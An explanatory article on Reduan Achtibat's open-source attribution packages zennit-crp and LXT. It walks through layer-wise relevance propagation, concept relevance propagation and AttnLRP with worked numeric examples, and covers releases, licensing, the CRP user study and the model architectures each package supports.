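# Reduan Achtibat's open-source attribution tools: zennit-crp and LXT

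## What are zennit-crp and LXT, and what do they build on?

zennit-crp and LXT (short for LRP eXplains Transformers) are open-source Python packages that explain the predictions of neural networks. Both work with PyTorch, a widely used library for writing and training such networks. A user supplies a trained model and one input, and picks the output to explain: the class "dog" for a photograph, say, or the next word of a sentence. The package returns relevance scores, numbers that state how much each part of the input, and each unit inside the network, contributed to that output. The model needs no retraining.

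zennit-crp is mainly for image models. Its package page, zennit-crp's *Concept Relevance Propagation and Relevance Maximization*, documents a call that returns a heatmap (a display of relevance over the pixels), the model's prediction, and the activations and relevance scores of every layer the user chose to record. The user can also restrict the calculation to relevance that passes through particular internal units. LXT is for transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. The equivalent page, LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, describes scores for every input token (a word or a piece of one) and every neuron, all from a single backward pass through the network.

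Reduan Achtibat, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, is lead author of the papers behind both packages, and both repositories are under Achtibat's GitHub account. zennit-crp accompanies *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022), which introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP). The preprint came out in June 2022 under an earlier title, *From "Where" to "What"*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2023. Achtibat and Maximilian Dreyer contributed equally to the paper, which credits the software to Achtibat, Ilona Eisenbraun, Dreyer and Sebastian Lapuschkin.

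LXT accompanies *AttnLRP*, a paper by Achtibat, Hatefi, Dreyer, Aakriti Jain, Thomas Wiegand, Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Both papers extend an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### How LRP works

Attribution assigns each input or internal unit a score for its contribution to one model output. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) sorts attribution methods into four families. Some methods change the input and observe how the output changes. Some use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Others fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input. LRP belongs to the fourth family, which breaks the output score up, layer by layer, into contributions.

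Part of the case for the fourth family is that it needs less computation. In the AttnLRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues point out that repeatedly changing the input takes a great deal of computation, and that scoring internal units this way means repeating the process for each layer. Plain gradients take little computation, but they give noisy scores in deep networks. LRP takes about as much work as computing a gradient once. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* dates the method to 2015 and credits the institute's explainable AI group, together with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo.

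LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass, which produces logits, the network's raw scores for each class or possible next token before conversion to probabilities. The user picks one logit. Its value becomes the starting relevance, and every other output gets zero. LRP then works backward through the network, dividing the relevance at each layer's outputs among that layer's inputs, until it reaches the pixels or tokens.

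How to divide it depends on the type of layer. The most common type is the linear layer, where each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Here the basic recipe is the ε-rule, which gives each input a share in proportion to its product:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢ wⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

In this formula, xᵢ is the value of input i, wⱼᵢ is the weight connecting it to neuron j, zⱼ is the neuron's output, and Rⱼ is the relevance that has reached the neuron. The small number ε takes the same sign as zⱼ and prevents division by zero. The formula sums over neurons because one input usually feeds many of them and receives a share of relevance from each.

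A neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and no bias has products 6 and −1, so its output is 5. If this output is the logit to explain, the starting relevance is also 5. With ε ignored, the first input receives 6/5 of that relevance, which is 6, and the second receives −1/5 of it, which is −1. If the neuron were deeper in a network and received a relevance of 10 from the layers above, the shares would be 12 and −2.

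The −1 is negative relevance, which means the second input lowered the output and so counts as evidence against the prediction. Heatmaps usually show it in a different colour from evidence in favour.

The two shares, 6 and −1, add up to 5 again. This property is called conservation. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output logit, and each score can be read as a part of that logit. If a model gives "dog" a logit of 12 and the scores of the snout's pixels add up to 4, the snout contributed 4 of the 12.

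Conservation alone does not determine the right split, though. Giving each input 2.5 would also conserve the total but would be a useless explanation. Achtibat and colleagues therefore also require the split to follow the original function's behaviour as closely as possible. The ε-rule meets this requirement exactly for a single linear neuron. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 5 to −1, and this drop of 6 equals that input's relevance.

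Non-linear functions break this match. If the neuron is followed by a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, removing the first input lowers the result by only 5, from 5 to 0. LRP would still assign that input a relevance of 6, because it normally passes relevance unchanged through a function with one input and one output. Real networks contain thousands of such steps, so researchers have to measure whether LRP's scores reflect what a model relies on.

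The inputs also don't receive all the relevance when a neuron has a bias, a constant that most linear layers add to each neuron's sum. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its output rises to 6. With a starting relevance of 6, the ε-rule still assigns 6 and −1 to the inputs, for a total of 5, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. The original LRP paper of 2015 counts the bias as an extra input with a fixed value of one, so relevance is still conserved, but the bias's share never reaches the pixels or tokens. Achtibat and colleagues mention two ways to enforce strict conservation, and the options give the following results for the example neuron.

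| Treatment of the bias | First input | Second input | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias keeps its share | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Inputs divide the bias's share equally | 6.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Calculation leaves the bias out | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6 |

The number ε also absorbs a little, as a small bias would. In the version without a bias, an ε of 0.1 would shrink the shares to about 5.88 and −0.98.

### Zennit and its module requirement

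zennit-crp does not contain its own LRP code. For that it relies on Zennit, a PyTorch library by Christopher Anders, David Neumann, Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller and Lapuschkin, which Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) first described in a preprint, also titled *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*. They wrote it because PyTorch lacked a full implementation of LRP. Existing toolkits offered only the simplest variants, or none.

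Zennit reuses PyTorch's machinery for training. PyTorch records every operation during a forward pass, then follows the record in reverse during the backward pass to compute gradients. PyTorch code usually packages each layer as a module, and modules accept hooks, which are small functions that run at set moments.

Anders and colleagues explain that Zennit uses one hook to insert a dummy operation, which returns its input unchanged, before a module runs. During the backward pass, another hook stores the value that arrives at the module's output. When the pass reaches the dummy operation, Zennit applies the LRP rule to the stored value and overwrites the gradient with the result. The user calls PyTorch's normal backward function and gets relevance in place of the gradient. In Zennit's own examples, the starting relevance for the chosen class is 1 instead of the logit, so the scores are fractions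 of the logit.

Different layers need different rules, and an object called a composite assigns them. One of Zennit's ready-made composites applies the ε-rule to fully connected layers and the γ-rule to convolutional layers, which are standard in image models. The γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. The first convolutional layer gets a special rule that accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

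This design requires models to consist entirely of PyTorch modules, including activation functions such as ReLU, as Zennit's *Getting started* states. Zennit can't attach its hooks to an operation written as a plain function call or an arithmetic operator, because that operation has no module.

ResNet, a popular family of image models, is a small example of the problem. Its blocks add their input to their output, and the usual code does this with PyTorch's built-in addition. Zennit cannot attribute that step, so it temporarily replaces the model with a version that performs the addition through a module. The library includes such adapters, called canonizers, for ResNet and a few other common architectures.

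Transformers have many more of these steps. Their attention mechanism multiplies matrices that the network has just computed and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Programmers often write both operations as function calls inside a larger module, which is one reason for a separate library.

The other reason is mathematical. Achtibat and colleagues argue that even with a module for every operation, the standard LRP rules do not suit softmax, products of two computed matrices, or layer normalization, which rescales values between layers. The AttnLRP paper introduces new rules for these operations, and LXT implements them.

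LXT's code is "heavily inspired by Zennit", according to its page, which also lists Zennit as fully compatible with LXT's original, explicit variant. A later paper, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), presents DynamicLRP, another way around the module requirement. It applies LRP to the individual operations in PyTorch-style computation records instead of to modules.

### Releases

The zennit-crp repository dates from 7 June 2022, the same month as the preprint. RepositoryStats' *rachtibat/zennit-crp* shows little activity since the journal version. At the end of January 2025 it counted 124 commits (saved changes to the code), the last about eight months old, and one formal release, version 0.6.0 of 23 May 2023. Yet zennit-crp's page describes the project as "under active development" and tells users to expect changes to the interface. The experiments in the CRP paper used zennit-crp 0.6 with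 Zennit 0.4.6 and PyTorch 1.13.1. The 2026 paper by Anders and colleagues refers readers to the documentation for a later version of Zennit, 1.0.0.

LXT has changed more than zennit-crp. In January 2025 its GitHub page, *LRP eXplains Transformers*, still described the software as a first version, released early because of high community interest. LXT then offered only the explicit variant, which replaces each transformer operation with a custom function that computes relevance in the backward pass. In February 2025 *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (Arras et al., 2025) introduced the technique behind a second, efficient variant, which adjusts ordinary gradients instead. Version 2.1 of LXT contains both. Its developers recommend the efficient variant to most users, and LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* presents the slower explicit variant as a tool for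 debugging and for understanding the method.

### Licences and the patent notice

zennit-crp's page gives its licence as the "BSD 3-Clause Clear License". LXT's page names the "BSD-3 Clause License". According to the page, this licence means that a patent covers LRP and that only personal and scientific use is free.

The European Patent Office's record for *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021) lists a European patent on redistributing a network's output score backward onto its inputs. The patent has a priority date of 20 March 2015, and its granted version was published on 28 July 2021. The record also lists granted patents in Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The US application, Bach, Binder and colleagues' *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), names two applicants, TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the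 parent organisation of Achtibat's institute. Samek, a co-author of both of Achtibat's papers, is one of the five inventors.

It is less clear where the restriction to personal and scientific use comes from. The ordinary BSD 3-Clause text, which the Paul Scherrer Institute's *BSD 3-Clause License* (2025) reproduces, allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the software on three conditions. Two require keeping the copyright notice with the source code and with compiled copies, and the third forbids using the copyright holder's name to endorse derived products. None of them limits what the software can be used for, and the text does not mention patents.

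Fraunhofer's *The Clear BSD License* (2023), from another of its software projects, has the same three conditions as the ordinary BSD licence but also states that it grants no patent rights. That would fit the part of LXT's notice about patents, but LXT's page names the ordinary licence. LXT's page also presents a limit to personal or scientific use as a consequence of its licence, but neither standard text contains that limit.

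## How does zennit-crp show which concepts a model used?

A heatmap shows where in an image a model found evidence, but not what it found there. In the CRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues give the example of bird classifiers, whose heatmaps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. A highlighted head could mean that the model used the colour of the eye, the shape of the beak or a stripe in the feathers. zennit-crp helps tell these apart. It calculates how much each concept inside the network contributed and where in the image, and it collects example images that the user can use to work out what the concept is.

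By default, zennit-crp defines a concept as one channel. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded at each position. Because the filter is the same at every position, zennit-crp treats the whole channel as a detector for one feature.

### Conditional attribution

CRP runs the same backward pass as LRP, except that at a chosen layer it sets the relevance to zero in all but the chosen channels. The relevance that reaches the pixels is the part of the explanation that passed through those channels.

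A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the effect:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, both hidden neurons equal 3 and the output is 9. The ε-rule, with ε ignored, gives h₁ a relevance of 6 and h₂ a relevance of 3, because these are the amounts they add to the output.

To condition on h₁, CRP deletes the 3 and passes on only the 6. The inputs added 2 and 1 to h₁, so they receive 4 and 2. To condition on h₂, CRP passes on only the 3. The inputs added 4 and −1 to h₂, so they receive 4 and −1.

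| Relevance passes through | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| h₂ only | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The two conditional explanations add up to the ordinary one. Ordinary LRP gives x₂ a score of only 1, which hides that x₂ supported the output through h₁ and counted against it through h₂.

The totals measure how much each concept contributed. In one of the paper's examples, the heatmap for "dog" is strong around the animal's eye, but a channel that responds to fur contributed more in total. The fur looks faint because its relevance is spread over many pixels.

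Users can also add up a concept's relevance within one region of the image. Achtibat and colleagues use this to draw a "concept atlas", which colours each region by the concept that contributed most there. In the atlas for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, concepts they named "red spot" and "black eyes" dominate the head, and two "dots" concepts fill most of the upper body.

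Users can combine conditions. Relevance may pass through any of the channels they pick within one layer, but if they pick channels in different layers, it has to pass through a chosen channel in each.

### Using the package

The user first chooses the LRP rules. zennit-crp's quickstart uses Zennit's ready-made `EpsilonPlusFlat` composite, which applies the ε-rule to fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule to most convolutional layers and the flat rule to the first one. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions, and the flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs.

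These rules give cleaner heatmaps in deep networks, but they change the scores. If h₂ in the example were part of a convolutional layer, the z⁺-rule would split its relevance into 3 and 0 instead of 4 and −1, and the evidence against the output would disappear. Negative relevance can still reach the convolutional layers from the fully connected layers above.

The quickstart also adds a canonizer, `SequentialMergeBatchNorm`, which merges batch normalization into the neighbouring layer. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values, and merging it makes the LRP rules work better.

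Next, the user passes the model to `CondAttribution`, which runs the conditional backward passes. The user also creates a `ChannelConcept`, which defines each channel as a concept. Users can substitute their own definition.

The user writes the conditions as a dictionary. For example, `{'features.27': [50], 'y': [1]}` selects the relevance for output 1 that passes through channel 50 of the layer `features.27`. The user then calls the `CondAttribution` object with the image, the conditions, the composite and the names of the layers to record.

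To find the channels that mattered most, the user passes a layer's recorded relevance to the `ChannelConcept` object and sorts the result. The quickstart does this for `features.40`. The backward pass reaches this layer before `features.27`, where relevance is restricted to channel 50, so the ranking covers the whole explanation for output 1. In a layer closer to the input than `features.27`, the ranking would cover only the relevance that passed through channel 50.

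The last component, `FeatureVisualization`, runs through a dataset and finds example images for each channel. This is the slow part. According to zennit-crp's page, it takes 30 minutes on a Titan RTX graphics card for the widely used image classifier VGG-16 and the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The paper reports that ranking ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for all 13 convolutional layers took 21 minutes on the same card. Calculating masks, which black out the irrelevant parts of the example images, took another 28 minutes. Users do this preprocessing only once, according to Fraunhofer HHI. After that, explaining a new prediction through its most relevant concepts takes less than a second, and computing heatmaps for all 512 channels of a layer takes about eight seconds.

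### Choosing example images

The usual way to find out what a channel detects is activation maximization, which selects the images that activate the channel most strongly. zennit-crp offers this, but it also introduces relevance maximization, which selects the images in which the channel contributed most to the prediction. Each method gives every image a score and keeps the highest-scoring ones:

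Activation maximization: T(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

Relevance maximization: T(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

Here x is an image, i runs over the positions in the channel, and zᵢ and Rᵢ are the activation and relevance at position i. The symbol θ stands for the conditions, including the class to explain. Both methods can also use the highest value in the channel instead of the sum.

The two scores can differ because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. If the inputs of the example network rise to x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 8, then 2 × 3 − 8 = −2, so h₂ is zero and neither input receives any relevance through h₂.

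zennit-crp's page illustrates the difference with a channel of VGG-16. Activation maximization suggests that the channel detects white strokes, since it selects images such as spider webs and whiskers. Relevance maximization selects mostly white written characters.

Achtibat and colleagues found this channel while examining a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. Switching off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one by one, showed that they had helped the model but that it could recognise the safe without them. The researchers then searched for other classes that relied on the white-stroke channel. Several, including whistles, mops and can openers, had similar watermarks in their images. But the model also used the channel legitimately, for a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so deleting it could harm those predictions.

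Another VGG-16 channel responds most strongly to brightly coloured cars and to vegetables with a coarse pattern. But two of the three classes it is most relevant for are alligators and crocodiles. In the top alligator image, it was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the relevance. In the ambulance image that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

zennit-crp's page also cites a correlation of only 0.111 between activation and relevance. That number compares the average values of the neurons in a single channel of a ResNet, so it shows that the two can diverge but not how often they do. For one strongly active neuron, the paper reports a correlation of 0.547.

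A comparison across VGG-16's convolutional layers gives better evidence that the two methods select different images. With summed scores, their selections overlapped by less than 30% on average. Relevance maximization was also less sensitive to the choice between the sum and the highest value. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both kinds of examples. Their human study did not test which kind helps people identify a channel's feature more accurately.

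Relevance maximization has its own bias. When the backward pass starts from the logit, as the paper recommends, images the model classifies with high confidence tend to rank higher.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph breaks a concept down into concepts from lower layers. CRP restricts relevance to one channel and passes it down a layer. The share each lower channel receives is its contribution to the concept in this prediction. The graph shows the largest contributors, with thicker lines for larger shares.

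In one example, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, partly through a channel that Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch". The main contributors to this channel from the layers below include channels for horizontal wood, brown knobbly shapes and colourful feathers. The same channel could have different contributors for a different image.

Each further split needs its own backward pass, because relevance from different channels would otherwise mix in the layer below. Splitting a concept into its top three contributors and then splitting each of those takes four passes. zennit-crp's page lists a tool for drawing the graphs as "coming soon".

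### How many channels a prediction depends on

A late layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, too many for a user to inspect, so Achtibat and colleagues measured how many matter for a prediction. They took 250 images that the model classified with a probability above 50% and switched off the layer's channels one by one, starting with the most relevant.

On average, switching off the 14 most relevant channels cut the model's confidence by 85%, and switching off the top 20 cut it by 95%. Switching off the least relevant channels first left confidence high until only a few channels remained. The ranking therefore picks out channels that the model relies on, although the test did not compare it with simpler rankings, such as one by activation.

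The relevance itself is less concentrated, with 58 channels needed to account for 85% of it and 100 for 95%. A user who looks at only the top five channels, as in many of the paper's figures, sees part of the explanation.

The choice of layer also matters, especially in a ResNet, where information can bypass a layer. In the ResNet that Achtibat and colleagues examined, one layer received about 52% of the relevance and another only 0.6%. When they switched off every channel in the layer with 0.6%, the model's average confidence stayed above 80%.

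### The human study

In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people without expertise in AI. They trained one version of VGG-16 on images where only 30 classes had a thick black border, so the model learned to use the border as a clue. They trained another version on images that all had the border, which made the border useless for telling classes apart.

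The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven per model, and judged whether the border had influenced each prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations. The study compared CRP with ordinary LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM, all popular methods that produce heatmaps.

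| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with relevance maximization | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CRP's lead is large. People in the CRP group recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed, but wrongly saw an influence in 27.4% of the other cases.

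The study's result is hard to apply to zennit-crp, though, because the CRP group was given suggested written labels for the concepts, while the package's users have to come up with their own. That group saw the four most relevant concepts, each with a label, a heatmap and example images. A program called MILAN drafted the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. The other groups saw only heatmaps, so the labels may account for part of CRP's lead.

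The task was also easier than most real investigations. The participants knew which flaw to look for, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The researchers had also picked clear-cut images, for which cropping out the border lowered the first model's logit by at least 20% and changed the second model's by less than 2%.

CRP received the lowest rating for clarity, perhaps because its explanations contain much more information. In a later talk, Lapuschkin (2024), one of the paper's authors, said concept-based explanations are more informative but also more work.

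### Limits and supported models

People choose names such as "red spot" by looking at example images, and Achtibat and colleagues describe their own labels as subjective. Some channels have no obvious name. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the face, but their example images did not make clear what they detected there. When the examples are too similar, as in a dataset of only birds, it is hard to tell which shared feature a channel responds to, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest adding images from other datasets.

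A channel can encode more than one feature, as the channel for cars and alligators does. Several channels can also respond to similar things. The paper describes a group of VGG-16 channels that all respond to buttons or keys but that the model uses differently. Channels for round buttons count in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts does the opposite. Merging these channels into one "button" concept would hide that difference.

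zennit-crp's page links to two tutorial notebooks and mentions basic automated tests, but doesn't list the architectures they cover. Its example code is for VGG-16. The paper's experiments, which are a better guide to supported models, covered VGG-16 with and without batch normalization, ResNet34, the small image classifier LeNet-5 and a small network for heart recordings. *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, a tutorial for the underlying library, Zennit, uses VGG11 and ResNet18, and users can substitute other versions.

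All of these are convolutional networks. The paper presents CRP as a method applicable to almost any model, but the package depends on Zennit's rules and module requirement, so a transformer would need additional work. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (2023), Dreyer, Achtibat and others extended CRP to models that locate objects in images. Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* documents a separate implementation for the programming language Julia.

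The documentation for zennit-crp is also still under development, according to the package page, which refers readers to the tutorials instead. The page also notes that some of the code lacks explanatory comments.

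## How does LXT explain a transformer, and which models does it support?

LXT implements AttnLRP, in which Achtibat and colleagues give each operation of a transformer its own LRP rule.

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the attention output is the weighted sum of the values.

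A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, using linear layers with an activation function such as SiLU or GELU between them. In Llama and many other recent language models, this block is gated, meaning it computes two vectors and multiplies them number by number. Normalization layers divide each vector by a measure of its overall size to keep the numbers in a stable range.

| Operation | AttnLRP's rule |
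|---|---|
| Linear layer, addition | ε-rule |
| Activation function | Identity rule: the input receives all the relevance |
| Product of two variables, as in gated layers | Each factor receives half |
| Matrix multiplication, as in attention | ε-rule divides relevance among the products, then each factor receives half |
| Softmax | Rᵢ(input) = xᵢ · [Rᵢ(output) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(output)] |
| Normalization | Identity rule for the division |

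### Products

Suppose a network multiplies 2 by 3, and the result has a relevance of 6. The ε-rule works on an input and a fixed weight, so applying it means treating one of the factors as the weight. With 3 as the weight, the input 2 receives all 6. But the network also computed the 3, so it must get a score too, and with 2 as the weight, the 3 also receives 6. The total has doubled to 12. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the same doubling happens whenever a network multiplies two matrices it has computed.

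AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half, which is 3. The paper justifies the even split with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Removing either factor would make the product zero, so both get equal credit.

The even split has a weakness when a network multiplies more than two numbers, because each number's share of the relevance depends on which two the network multiplies first. In 2 × 3 × 5, multiplying 2 by 3 first gives half of the relevance to the 5 and a quarter each to the 2 and the 3. Multiplying 3 by 5 first gives half to the 2, although the product is still 30. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues) proves that AttnLRP's product rules violate implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. The paper also confirms the problem experimentally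 in linear attention layers, a variant of attention without softmax.

### Softmax

In the softmax rule, xᵢ is a score, sᵢ is its softmax weight, and Rᵢ(output) is the relevance that has reached that weight. A small attention step shows how the rule works with the even split.

If a token has scores of 2 and 0.9 for two other tokens, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. With values of 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. If the output starts with a relevance of 5, the two products receive 3 and 2. Each product's relevance is then split evenly between its weight and its value, so the first weight and value receive 1.5 each, and the second receive 1 each.

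The softmax rule passes the weights' relevance on to the scores:

First score: 2 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.75

Second score: 0.9 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.5) ≈ 0.34

The first score's relevance is negative because raising that score would move weight away from the larger value, 8, and lower the output.

The relevance of the attention scores adds up to −0.41, although the attention weights received 2.5. AttnLRP attributes the missing 2.91 to a hidden bias in softmax. Achtibat and colleagues argue that softmax behaves as if it had a bias, since it returns equal positive weights even when every score is zero. As a result, LXT's token scores usually don't add up to the logit, even for a model without ordinary biases.

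Earlier LRP variants enforced conservation here, for example by dividing the bias's share of the relevance equally among the scores. That can give relevance to a score of zero, and the ε-rule in the layer below then divides by a number close to zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a Llama 2 prompt, relevance ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmap looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, relevance stayed between −4 and 4.

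CP-LRP, another earlier variant, avoids the problem by treating the attention weights as constants. In the example, the values would receive 3 and 2, and the scores would receive nothing. CP-LRP can therefore show which tokens supplied information, but not which queries and keys made the model attend to them.

### Activation functions and normalization

Activation functions pass their relevance on unchanged. Normalization is harder because every number in the input vector affects the divisor. Doubling the vector barely changes the result, so a calculation based on the ordinary gradient would assign it almost no total relevance. According to Achtibat and colleagues, a hidden bias would absorb about 99% of the relevance with common settings. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a constant, as CP-LRP already did, and uses the ε-rule for the layer's linear parts.

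In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP methods for transformers still omit positional encoding, which gives the model each token's position. They find that this omission violates conservation.

### Two ways to run the same rules

LXT's explicit variant follows the LRP formulas literally, so it needs a custom function for every operation whose gradient differs from its LRP rule, even simple additions. For their demonstrations, LXT's developers edited the models' source code line by line. A `Composite` object can also replace some operations automatically, and the developers used different composites to compare AttnLRP with CP-LRP.

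The efficient variant comes from *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which took an existing LRP technique that uses ordinary gradients wherever possible and extended it to AttnLRP.

The technique works because, in a linear layer, the ε-rule with ε set to zero equals input times gradient. For the earlier example neuron with inputs 2 and 1, the gradients are the weights, 3 and −1, so input times gradient gives 6 and −1, the same scores as the ε-rule. Arras and colleagues prove that this equality carries over from layer to layer. The softmax rule also equals input times gradient, so neither linear layers nor softmax need changes.

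Multiplying each input by its gradient counts a product twice. In 2 × 3, the gradient is 3 for the 2 and 2 for the 3, so each input gets 6 and the total is 12, twice the product. The efficient variant halves both gradients, so each input gets 3 and the total is 6.

For activation functions, LXT replaces the gradient with the ratio of output to input. For example, SiLU turns an input of 1 into about 0.731. If that output has a relevance of 0.731, the identity rule should pass exactly this amount to the input. Multiplying the input by the ratio, 0.731 / 1, gives the correct amount, whereas using the ordinary gradient of 0.928 would create extra relevance.

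The efficient variant stops the gradient from flowing through the divisor in normalization layers. PyTorch does the rest of the backward pass as usual, then the user multiplies the input by the gradient once at the end.

Arras and colleagues measured the speed gain by comparing their own toolbox, LRPx, with the version of LXT available in February 2025. LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on a small BERT model and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT's efficient variant uses the same technique as LRPx, but these figures do not measure its speed.

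### From a prompt to token scores

LXT's *Quickstart* explains a prediction by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model's code comes from transformers, a Hugging Face library with code for many models. The prompt is a passage about Mount Everest, followed by a question about how high climbers got in 1922 and an answer that breaks off after "reached 8,". LXT then shows which tokens contributed to the model's next token.

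The user first calls `monkey_patch` on the library's Llama module. This installs the modified gradients by replacing parts of the code while the program runs, without changing the files on disk. The user then loads the model and turns off gradients for its weights to save memory.

Memory can still run out, because a backward pass needs the activations of every layer. The tutorial therefore offers gradient checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the others in a second forward pass. LXT also works with models compressed to four bits per weight, as long as the calculation uses a more precise number format.

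Tokens reach the model as whole-number IDs, and PyTorch can't compute gradients for whole numbers. The user therefore converts the IDs to embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and runs the model on those. The tutorial then picks the largest logit at the last position and calls PyTorch's `backward` function on it.

Multiplying each embedding by its gradient gives one relevance score per number in the vector, and adding these up gives one score per token. For the heatmap, the tutorial divides all token scores by the largest absolute score, so the displayed values lie between −1 and 1 and are no longer in units of the logit.

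A second example shows why the sign of a relevance score matters. A BERT grammar classifier wrongly labelled a sentence containing "they has" as acceptable. In the explanation for that label, the word "has" received negative relevance. The model had detected evidence of the mistake, but other tokens outweighed it.

### Reading relevance inside the model

With the efficient variant, the same multiplication gives the relevance at any layer. PyTorch normally discards the gradients of inner layers, so the user has to keep them along with the activations and multiply the two. With the explicit variant, the gradient is already the relevance, so a hook on the layer can read it directly.

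LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* does this for TinyLlama, a small language model, and the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my". The model predicts "dogs". Hooks on each layer record the relevance of every token's vector:

- In the early layers, relevance lies partly on the start-of-text token, on part of the word "cats" and on the earlier "dogs".
- The last token, "my", has the highest relevance, because the model assembles its prediction there.
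- In the later layers, the other tokens hardly contribute, except that the start token's relevance turns negative.

LXT's developers suggest that the model may use the start token as a scratch pad, but the trace alone isn't enough to confirm that. The example also rescales each layer separately, so its colours can be used to compare the relevance of tokens within a layer, but not between layers.

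Achtibat and colleagues examined single neurons in Phi-1.5, another small language model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". AttnLRP ranked the neurons by relevance, and one in layer 17 stood out. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its outgoing weights raised the scores of words such as "freezing" and "Arctic".

The researchers then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, found through a prompt about children and sugar. The model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons can steer the output, but because the researchers changed both at once, it does not show how much the prediction depended on the "cold" neuron.

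### Supported models

LXT's package page lists the models that work with the efficient variant. The documentation lists several more that are available only in the explicit variant, which the developers no longer maintain.

| Model family | Variant | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3 | Both | |
| Gemma 3 | Efficient | |
| Qwen 2 | Efficient | |
| Qwen 3 | Efficient | Relevance skews toward the first token |
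| BERT | Efficient | |
| GPT-2 | Efficient | Developers advise contrastive explanations |
| Vision transformers from torchvision | Efficient | User must tune γ, with Zennit's rules |
| OpenCLIP (images and text) | Explicit | User must tune γ, with Zennit's rules |
| Mixtral 8x7b | Explicit | Needs about 30 GB of graphics memory, even when compressed |
| T5 | Explicit | |

The documentation's model list includes Qwen 3 but omits the caution about it, so the caution is easy to miss. Given that caution, a high score for the first token of a Qwen 3 prompt is weak evidence that the token mattered.

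GPT-2 is difficult for LRP because most of its logits are negative. This does not affect the model's predictions, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. But LRP starts from the logit's value, and a negative starting value can reverse the signs in the heatmap, especially for short prompts.

A contrastive explanation starts the backward pass with 1 for the chosen token and −1/N for each of the others, where N is the number of possible tokens. This roughly explains how far the chosen logit is above the average. If the chosen logit is −30 and the average is −35, the quantity to explain changes from −30 to about 5. LXT's developers report that this works well but have no benchmark for it. For GPT-2, they suggest CP-LRP as an alternative, which they say Arras and colleagues recommend for this model.

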